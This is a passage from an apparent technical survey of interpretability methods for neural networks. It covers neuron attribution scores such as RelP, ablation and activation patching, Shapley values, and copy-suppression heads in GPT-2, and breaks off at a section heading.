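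The halving corrects a double count. If a neuron's two readings are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The product's slope is 3 with respect to the first reading and 2 with respect to the second, so multiplying each reading by its slope gives 6 both times, or 12 in total. Halving gives 3 + 3 = 6. Without it, the score would double at every gated layer on the route. Freezing the normalisation factor fixes the earlier example, where the scores summed to zero. With the divisor held at 5, the stream (3, 4) gets scores of 0.6 and 0, which add up to the margin.

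When a model has no biases and the baseline is zero, RelP scores add up to the output, as long as they cover everything that carries a signal from one layer to the next. With a second prompt as the baseline, the sum is only approximate because the frozen numbers all come from the first prompt.

However, RelP does not count any effect a unit has by changing the frozen parts. For example, if a unit lowers the answer's score by shifting a later head's attention to a different word, RelP assigns it no contribution for that route.

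Tracing a signal through later layers still reveals much that measuring only its direct effect on the output would miss. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the contribution of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to the correct next token in 100 web documents in *ADAG*. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier position in the text, where its direct effect on that token is zero.

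### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

The most detailed test of RelP on neurons uses subject-verb agreement. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the difference in the model's output between the two forms of the next verb, such as "are" and "is". They paired each sentence with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to score the neurons and 40 for testing.

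To test a set of neurons, which they call a *circuit*, they replaced the activations of other neurons with averages over the data and measured the margin m:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m of the full model − m with nothing intact)

*Completeness* uses the same formula with everything except the circuit intact. (Elsewhere, "completeness" means that scores add up.) A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, a full model might have a margin of 4, which falls to 0.5 with nothing intact. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the remainder gives 0.7, then faithfulness is 0.94 and completeness is 0.06.

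About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, in a model with roughly 459,000 neurons at each position in the text. The attention heads worked normally throughout, so the result means that few neurons matter when attention is working. It does not show that 200 neurons can do the task alone.

Two choices made the circuit this small. First, Arora and colleagues used the activations of the MLP's hidden units, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller than using the MLP's output, as earlier work had done. They attribute this to the nonlinearity acting on each hidden unit separately, which gives individual units a meaning, whereas the output's entries are coordinates of the residual stream and largely arbitrary. Second, they used RelP, which outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten.

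They also scored the connections between neurons in two ways. Blocking the gradient through the MLPs in between measures only a neuron's direct effect on a later one, and letting it through measures the total effect. The direct scores worked better. About 100,000 connections among the top thousand neurons gave a faithfulness above 80 percent.

In a second experiment, the instruction-tuned version of the model answered questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP picked out 257 neurons, and in most of the 50 questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The scores were based on the sum of the five highest logits, so a neuron that raises all five equally gets a high score without favouring any of them. The circuit included only neurons with a positive score above a threshold, so it excluded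 opposing neurons.

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller circuit in Pythia-1b, an older model with a billion parameters. Eighteen neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal. The model had learned agreement by training step 2,000 of 143,000, but the number of neurons responsible kept shrinking long afterwards. Yao and colleagues used RelP scores only to identify candidate neurons, which they then checked by intervening on the activations.

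### Contributions in an image classifier

Contribution decomposition, or CODEC, applies hidden-unit scores to image recognition. Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure how much each channel of ResNet-50 contributed to the winning logit on 50,000 images. A channel is a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places. At every layer they studied, fewer channels accounted for most of the contributions than for most of the activity, and the contributions became more concentrated in deeper layers. Some highly active channels inhibited the output.

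In early layers, a channel that contributed strongly for the winning class at some places in the image tended to contribute strongly against it at others. In later layers, these positive and negative contributions became much less correlated. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both kinds to remove redundancy between neighbouring parts of an image, as cells in the retina do.

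They then trained a *sparse autoencoder* to find groups of channels that contribute together. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rebuilds its input from a few active elements. For each image class, they took the group most correlated with the class and either removed its leading channels or kept only those. Removing 2 percent of the channels, from the two groups most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. With only the selected channels kept, the network classified black widows accurately but did poorly on most other classes. Groups built from activations instead of contributions needed more channels for the same effect.

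Removing groups of channels worked less well in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50, though groups based on contributions still worked better than groups based on activations. All these groups used only channels whose summed contribution was positive, so the tests support the scores for units that favour a class but not for units that inhibit it.

### How signs cancel and how baselines flip them

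Adding up a channel's contributions over an image can hide most of what it does. Suppose the contributions at four places are +5, −4, +1 and −3. Summing the positive and negative values separately gives +6 and −7, but adding all four together gives −1, so the channel appears to have only a weak negative effect. Melander and colleagues separated the signs before summing when they compared signs across layers, but added the contributions together first when they built the groups.

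Averaging over inputs can also hide a neuron's contribution. A neuron that adds 2 to the correct answer's margin on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the rest has an average score of zero, although it may determine many individual answers. Averaging the absolute values of the scores as well would reveal its contribution.

The choice of baseline can change the sign of a neuron's contribution, even on a single prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular, and each unit of activation raises the plural verb's score by 1 relative to the singular verb's. The table shows the neuron's contribution to the correct verb's margin over the incorrect one.

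| Subject | Activation | Baseline: zero | Baseline: average (2) | Baseline: twin sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 3 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Singular | 1 | −1 | +1 | +2 |

With a singular subject, the neuron opposes the correct verb if the baseline is zero but supports it under the other two baselines. All three scores are correct, because the neuron pushes toward the plural verb, though less than it usually does and less than it would if the subject were plural. A claim that a unit opposes an answer is therefore incomplete without the baseline. Zero is the right baseline for measuring what a neuron adds to this output, and the twin sentence is the right one for measuring whether the neuron helps the model distinguish singular from plural subjects.

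### How the methods compare

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB) ranks attribution methods by how well the components they select reproduce a model's behaviour. It keeps the top-scoring components, replaces the activations of the others with those from a second prompt, and measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes. Most of its tests concern whole attention heads and MLP layers, or the connections between them, rather than single neurons.

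One of its measures is the average distance between faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues report these averages over five tasks for Llama 3.1, for methods that score connections:

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| RelP | 0.08 |
| Activation difference × gradient | 0.08 |
| IG-inputs | 0.10 |
| IG-activations | 0.16 |
| Random choice | 0.74 |

RelP's advantage over the plain gradient disappears at this coarser level. It did better on one set of science questions but worse on another set and on a multiple-choice task.

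A newer approach learns the scores by training. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, give each component a score s, initially zero. At every step they draw a random budget k and compute a mask α = sigmoid(s + c) for each component, with c chosen so that the masks add up to k. Each component then sends on

α × its own value + (1 − α) × its value on the second prompt

and gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. Because the budget keeps changing, the result is a single ranking in which each smaller circuit sits inside the larger ones, like the dolls in the method's name. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are a version of integrated gradients. Further training lets them depart from it.

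The scores rank components but don't divide up the output, since adding the same number to every score changes nothing. *Matryoshka Attribution* presents this as a strength, citing a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. The theorem states that methods whose scores add up and are linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. Computing the scores takes thousands of training steps instead of one backward pass.

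In September 2026 the method led MIB's official ranking with 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. The ranking uses the area under the faithfulness curve, which would be about 1 if the circuits matched the full model exactly at every size. Values far above 1 mean that the partial circuits favour the answer more strongly than the whole model does, which can happen when they leave out components that lower the margin. Finding such components can therefore raise the score, but a score of 5.6 doesn't mean that the circuits imitate the model well. Arora, Acharya and colleagues themselves criticise the measure because faithfulness has no upper limit and large circuits dominate the score. Even with a random ranking of components, circuits containing at least half of them contribute about 0.25.

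Their alternative measures how often a circuit still favors the right answer, and gives more weight to small circuits. By that standard, the method's lead is much smaller. It beats integrated gradients or comes close behind, depending on the type of component. They also found that rankings from the weaker gradient methods differed from those of the trained scores for MLP layers, but not for attention heads.

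### Neurons or learned features

All these methods can score any unit, so the choice of method doesn't settle which units to use. For several years most researchers preferred learned features to neurons because they had found *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on a model's activations represents them with a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at once. But it reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so an attribution to features always includes an error term that nobody can interpret.

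Arora and colleagues found that, with activations as the unit and RelP as the method, neuron circuits for verb agreement were about as small and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. This weakens one argument for using autoencoder features instead of neurons. The result shows that neurons are efficient units for attribution, but not that a person can say what each one does.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is considered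 a single function.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the Stanford researcher Chris Potts called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. They still found some truly polysemantic neurons.

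inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models with the same limit on the error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. A list of the neurons behind one prediction thus gets longer as models grow. Both studies kept the neurons with the strongest activations, however. A ranking by contribution could well need fewer.

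Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from the texts that activate it, and the automatic description of those texts doesn't mention "John". The neuron does this with negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its write vector.

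Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that neurons might have less superposition than the residual stream because the stream needs compression far more, and superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. This is an argument about how trained models probably work, not a measurement.

Neurons are also practical for studying contributions because each has an actual outgoing weight and an activation that researchers can change without a second model. Learned tools are still better at some tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

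A circuit of several hundred neurons is still too large for a person to read through, so researchers group the neurons. *ADAG* groups neurons only if both their inputs and their effects are similar, because neurons with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. With 16 groups on the state-capital questions, 0.1 percent of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4 percent for a standard clustering method.

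## What happens when units are removed

Attribution methods estimate how much the output depends on a unit. A more direct test is to remove the unit and run the network again. Mozer and Smolensky (1988), in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance this way:

relevance of unit i = error without unit i − error with unit i

Large outgoing weights don't guarantee that a hidden unit is relevant to the output, since its effects may cancel out or fail to get past later units. The unit may also have nearly the same activation on every input, in which case a constant bias could replace it.

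Measuring relevance directly takes a separate pass through the training data for every unit, so Mozer and Smolensky looked for an approximation. They multiplied each unit's activation a by a coefficient α, which is 1 for a normal unit and 0 for a removed one, and estimated the effect of going from 1 to 0 from the slope at 1:

relevance ≈ −∂E/∂α

Since α only multiplies the activation a, ∂E/∂α equals a × ∂E/∂a. The estimate is therefore activation times gradient with the sign reversed, where the gradient is that of the error E instead of a logit.

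The estimate works badly with the squared error (t − o)², where t is the target and o the output. The slope of the squared error is proportional to t − o, so it shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target, even if removing the unit would ruin the output. Mozer and Smolensky measured relevance with the absolute error |t − o| instead. In one test, a network with four binary inputs had to output "yes" when inputs A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the A-and-B rule, which alone gives the right answer for fifteen of the sixteen input patterns, and another learned the all-off exception. The absolute error gave them relevances of 1.49 and 0.17. The squared error gave 0.029 and 0.033, wrongly ranking the exception unit higher.

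The researchers then repeatedly removed the least relevant hidden unit and retrained the network. To their surprise, the network often still met its performance target after a removal, even before retraining.

### Optimal Brain Damage

At a minimum of the training error, the slope with respect to α is zero for every hidden unit. Changing α only rescales the unit's outgoing weights, and at a minimum no tiny change in the weights affects the error to first order. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, used the curvature of the error instead, and scored single weights rather than units. If the weights u change by small amounts δu, the error changes by

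δE = Σ g_i δu_i + ½ Σ h_ii δu_i² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} h_ij δu_i δu_j + higher terms

where g are the slopes and h the second derivatives. Three assumptions simplify this:

1. Training has converged, so the slopes are zero and the first sum disappears.
2. Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion costs alone, so the third sum disappears.
3. The error is nearly quadratic, so the higher terms disappear.

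Deleting a weight means δu = −u, which leaves

saliency = h u² / 2

A weight of 0.1 with h = 200 has a saliency of 1, while a weight of 2 with h = 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2. *Second order derivatives for network pruning* also warns that small weights can be necessary for a low error, and it criticises the second assumption.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the measure on a digit-recognition network with 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting those with the smallest magnitude. The saliencies predicted the rise well for about the first 800 deletions and then underestimated it, partly because the neglected cross terms had grown. This underestimate can occur when two weights have the same effect on the output. For example, if the error is ½(u₁ + u₂ − 2)² and both weights are 1, each has a saliency of 0.5. The predicted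 rise in error from deleting both is therefore 1, but the actual rise is 2.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Removing a unit, or *ablating* it, means putting another number in place of its activation. Each choice of number answers a different question:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. It asks what the network would output if the unit sent nothing.
- *Mean ablation* uses the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. It asks how much it matters that the activation on this input differs from the average.
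- *Resample ablation* uses the activation from another input, chosen at random. It asks how much the output depends on the activation belonging to this input.

Suppose a unit's activation varies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and its outgoing weight to the margin of A over B is 0.5. On one input, the activation is 6 and the margin is 2.

| Ablation | Activation | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
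| None | 6 | 2.0 | A |
| Zero | 0 | −1.0 | B |
| Mean | 5 | 1.5 | A |
| Resample, from an input with activation 4 | 4 | 1.0 | A |

Setting a unit's output to zero (zero ablation) can make the unit look decisive even if most of its output is the same on every input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation, which substitutes the unit's average output over a reference set, and resample ablation, which substitutes its output on another input from that set, delete only the information that varies across the set. If every sentence in the set has a plural subject, a unit that signals plural subjects may look irrelevant under either method.

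Each of these replacements can do harm in some networks. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant part of a transformer can give later components inputs unlike their usual ones. But *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in image networks, possibly because those networks used ReLU units, which are often at zero anyway. A unit's mean may be a value it never takes, such as 5 for a unit that is 0 half the time and 10 the other half.

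*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm from removing a unit. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the unit carried. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which may cause later layers to process the input as if it were a different one or one unlike any in training. The paper's method, *optimal ablation*, replaces the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage on average over a task. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants.

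In a test on GPT-2 small, the model had to complete sentences by naming the person who receives something. For the median attention head or MLP layer, replacing the output with the optimal constant, the one that does the least damage, did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. On this task, then, most of the damage measured by the usual methods came from spoofing, in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers. The test covered whole heads and layers, so the proportions may differ for single neurons.

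### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces an activation with its value from a second, deliberately chosen input:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, and run the model on both.
2. Run the model on the first prompt again, but give the chosen unit its activation from the second.
3. Measure how far the margin m has moved toward its value on the second prompt:

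effect = (m patched − m first) / (m second − m first)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the whole difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the effect can fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot or push the model in the opposite direction.

Patching tests whether the difference between two inputs can reach the output through a unit, but it doesn't test whether the network needs the unit. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the two don't always coincide. Suppose two units each contribute −0.5 to the margin on the first prompt and +1 on the second, and nothing else contributes. The margin on the first prompt is −1. Patching in either unit's value from the second prompt changes the margin to 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and reverses the answer. Deleting either unit leaves a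 margin of −0.5 and the same answer. Each unit therefore looks sufficient to change the answer if we only patch, and dispensable if we only delete. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends using both methods and repeating them on new prompts.

### Are class-selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter most. They measured selectivity as

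selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that drives it most and μ_rest its average on all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) deleted units one at a time from three kinds of network and compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in loss on new images. In convolutional networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map. The rank correlation was 0.095 for networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and −0.428 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation. In an ImageNet network, deleting selective units did no more harm than deleting others. They concluded that "cat neurons" were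 no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that deleting one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They deleted a unit that responds to beds from a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it did predict the largest drop in accuracy on a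 single class.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, questioned this use of ablation because deleting a selective unit from a trained network can't show whether the network had to learn selective units. They instead added a term to the training objective that discouraged or encouraged selectivity. Discouraging it improved accuracy by more than 2 percent in one network. In another, they reduced average selectivity about twentyfold while accuracy fell by only about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that deleting selective neurons does more damage in the first epochs of training than later.

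The 2018 finding still stands as a claim about overall performance. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) still cite it for the claim that selectivity predicts importance poorly, and also cite experiments in which changing interpretable units did alter a model's behaviour. They add that even a successful ablation shows only that a unit matters, not what it computes.

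### When either of two units is enough

If a network answers correctly as long as at least one of two units is present, removing either one alone doesn't change its score. Single removals therefore make both units look useless, even though removing both eliminates the whole score. The opposite error occurs when the network needs both units. Removing either one then eliminates the whole score, so the two losses add up to twice the total.

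| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both units | 1 | 1 |
| Score with one unit | 1 | 0 |
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found a similar gap in a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Removing all blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the drops from removing each of those blocks on its own.

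The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in the 1950s, divides a joint result among its contributors. One starts with all the units removed and restores them one at a time in some order, recording how much each unit changes the score v when it joins. A unit's Shapley value is its average over all n! orders of the n units:

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ over orders [v(units before i, and i) − v(units before i)]

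Shapley values can't distinguish two units that duplicate each other from two that work only together. If either unit is enough, the first one added raises the score by 1 and the second adds nothing. If the network needs both, the first adds nothing and the second raises the score by 1. Each unit comes first in half of the possible orders, so its average contribution is one half in both cases.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a score among units that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable units get equal shares, a unit that never changes the score gets nothing, and when two scores are added, each unit's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of the two scores.

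In the four-unit network from the beginning, the contributions to the logit were +2.4, +1.2, −0.9 and −0.5. If the score is the logit, these are also the Shapley values, because each unit adds the same amount whichever others are present. The values change if the score is 1 when the logit is above zero and 0 otherwise:

| Unit | Deleting it changes the answer? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.75 |
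| 2 | no | 0.42 |
| 3 | no | −0.08 |
| 4 | no | −0.08 |

Unit 3 now has a negative value, although deleting it from the full network changes nothing. In 2 of the 24 orders, it is added after units 2 and 4 but before unit 1, and adding it lowers the logit from 0.7 to −0.2.

An exact calculation needs the score for every possible set of units. For 200 units that is 2²⁰⁰ sets, or about 10⁶⁰, so researchers instead average over a random sample of the orders in which units can be removed. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) save further time by skipping the calculation when so few units are present that the network doesn't work at all, and by taking the most samples for units whose place among the top k is still unclear.

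Ghorbani and Zou assigned a value to each of the 17,216 filters in the image classifier Inception-v3, then removed filters by mean ablation. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 percent, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8 percent. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. Removing the top thirty reduced accuracy to chance. When they ranked filters by conductance instead, they had to remove twice as many to get the same result.

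### Weight size and importance

*Who Does What in Deep Learning* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether neurons with large weights are the important ones. Dixit and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 5 to 200 neurons to recognise MNIST digits, with ten training runs for each design. Some networks had weight decay (an L2 penalty), others an L1 penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights, and others no penalty. They estimated each hidden neuron's Shapley value, which is its contribution to accuracy, by zeroing it in many combinations with others, and compared this with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights.

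Without a penalty, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task required, and rose in larger networks. With an L1 penalty, it was high at every size.

Their explanation is that every neuron contributes in a network that is only just large enough, so importance varies little with weight size. In a larger network, a few neurons can dominate and acquire larger weights, and a penalty strengthens this pattern by shrinking unneeded weights. The correlation under L1 may mostly separate neurons in use from those the penalty has nearly switched off. If so, weight size would be a good guide to which neurons can be deleted but a worse guide to the relative importance of the rest.

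In earlier work, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicated its importance, and Zhou and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights correlated with the damage from deleting it. The MNIST experiment shows that the connection between a unit's weights and its importance depends on the size of the network and how it was trained.

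Deleting neurons in groups confirmed that the penalties concentrate the work. The networks here had 200 hidden neurons:

| Training | Without the top 40 | Without the bottom 160 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 or L2 penalty | accuracy falls to chance | no effect |
| No penalty | accuracy falls to 50% | slight fall |

Removing the top 40 neurons did more damage under L1 than under L2. In the unpenalised networks, some neurons helped recognise certain digits but contributed negatively to others, which an overall value near zero can hide.

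Dixit and colleagues also studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight MLP blocks, called *experts*, in each of its 32 layers. A router sends each token to two of the eight. They used 1,000 random orders to estimate how much each of the 256 experts contributed to arithmetic, language identification and naming capital cities. This took almost nine days on one graphics processor. Removing one expert in the first layer lowered average accuracy by 16 percent from 87.8 percent, whereas removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference.

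They then removed experts according to their contribution to arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the full model scored about 65 percent:

| Experts removed | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | rises slightly |
| The 5 lowest | falls by 4% on average |
| The 70 lowest | falls by 14% |
| One of the highest-ranked | falls about as much as without the 70 lowest |
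| The 40 highest | falls to zero |

Dixit and colleagues suggest that the router sometimes picks the lowest-ranked expert when another would do better. The rise in accuracy was small, though, and removing the five lowest-ranked experts already reduced accuracy, so a low rank doesn't mean that an expert is harmful.

### When a removal improves the output

Deleting an opposing unit strengthens the network's answer, provided the other units keep their values. This benefits accuracy only if the answer is right; otherwise it reinforces the error. Deleting a supporting unit may correct a wrong answer. So if removing a unit raises accuracy, that unit on balance pushed the network toward wrong answers on the inputs tested. The result doesn't show that the unit opposed the network's output on any particular input, and the unit's overall effect may differ on other inputs.

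Ghorbani and Zou trained a network on photographs of celebrities to classify faces by gender, then scored its filters by their contribution to accuracy on a second set of faces, which had equal numbers of black and white men and women. Removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy on the second set from 84.9 to 91.7 percent overall, and from 54.7 to 81.9 percent on black women. It slightly lowered accuracy on the celebrity photographs.

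Some gains come from competition between classes. Zhou and colleagues found that deleting a unit slightly helped a few classes, none of which had a meaningful connection to what the unit detected. A unit that supports "bedroom" also works against every other class, so removing it may stop the network from misclassifying some other rooms as bedrooms.

The choice of score can decide whether a removal counts as an improvement. When Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer from a digit-recognition network, its squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by half on the test data, but it misclassified fewer test digits. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, not with the correct answers. The original is perfect by that measure, so deleting an opposing unit can only count as damage, even if the model becomes more confident in a correct answer.

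### States that no input produces

A common objection to these experiments is that ablation and patching can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this can happen even when each activation is normal on its own. Suppose the activations of two units always fall within a circle of radius 1. Relative to the circle's centre, one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first unit's activation from the first input with the second unit's from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

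Such a state is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a route that the network never uses on real inputs. For example, if an opposing unit keeps a later ReLU unit at zero on every real input, deleting the opposing unit activates a ReLU unit that normally contributes nothing to the output.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how researchers could detect such cases. In four language models, they planted extra routes that stayed inactive on all of their test prompts, so they knew which interventions relied on them. Two common measures of how far an intervention had moved the activations from natural ones did not help. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", these measures did worse than chance at identifying right answers that came through a planted route. Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially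 likely to find these routes.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on activity outside a single unit's natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the search methods relied on such activity for about 30 percent of its successes on a verb-agreement task. These checks could miss routes where every unit stays within its natural range and only the combination is unusual.

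*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its interventions on the language model Gemma 3 kept activations within their natural range. Given Liu and Chen's results, this alone offers little reassurance. The paper's better argument is that the interventions moved activations about equally far from normal at several positions in the text but had the reported effect at only one.

Kousar and Zia used a similar control for ablation. They compared removing each block with adding a disturbance of the same size, whose entries were shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled disturbance lowered it by almost exactly as much. Most of that small loss therefore came from disturbing the network at a sensitive place, not from losing the block's information.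 In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention blocks, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled disturbance did. Removing all of MambaVision's blocks of one type at once also did far more damage than the shuffled disturbances, so together those blocks carried important information that removing them one at a time had barely revealed.

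## How language models combine signals that disagree

Removing a unit shows how much it matters, but not why a trained network would contain a unit that works against the network's own answers. Researchers have found attention heads and neurons that reliably do this in several language models, and have worked out when they are active and what they output.

### Heads that lower the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, asked GPT-2 small to continue texts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The model scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time, by 3.56 nats on average. To find the heads behind this margin, they took what each head sent to the output without passing through other heads, and replaced it with what the head sent on a sentence with three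 unrelated names. For three heads the margin fell sharply. For two others, 10.7 and 11.10, it rose sharply. (Head 10.7 is head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero.)

The first three heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction, so Wang and colleagues call them *name movers*. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, so they are called *negative name movers*. Their sign is set by the weights and doesn't depend on the sentence. When Wang and colleagues passed names through a name mover's weights, as though the head attended to nothing else, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time. With the sign of the output reversed, this happened 98 percent of the time for the negative heads, compared with 12 percent for an average head. A negative name mover therefore lowers the score of whichever name it attends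 to, which in these sentences is usually the correct one.

### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads "hedge" against costly mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, then studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that it follows a general rule, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they raise the score of "love".
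2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love", because its attention scores are highest for words that the model is currently predicting.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other words, including "war".

The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten tokens that the head lowers most. For 95.7 percent, predicting a token gives that token the highest attention score. In the sentences about Mary and John, the head lowers "Mary" even though this copied prediction is correct. The head also lowers the copied token less if the copying stops, which complicates ablation experiments.

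To measure how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only for the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the token itself. They then compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's whole direct effect:

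share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when nothing remains)

The rule accounted for 76.9 percent of the head's effect as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another and gives little weight to tokens with very low probabilities. It accounted for only 45 percent as measured by the absolute change in the model's loss, so it misses much of what the head does to unlikely tokens. McDougall and colleagues also don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

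### Why weakening a guess can reduce the loss

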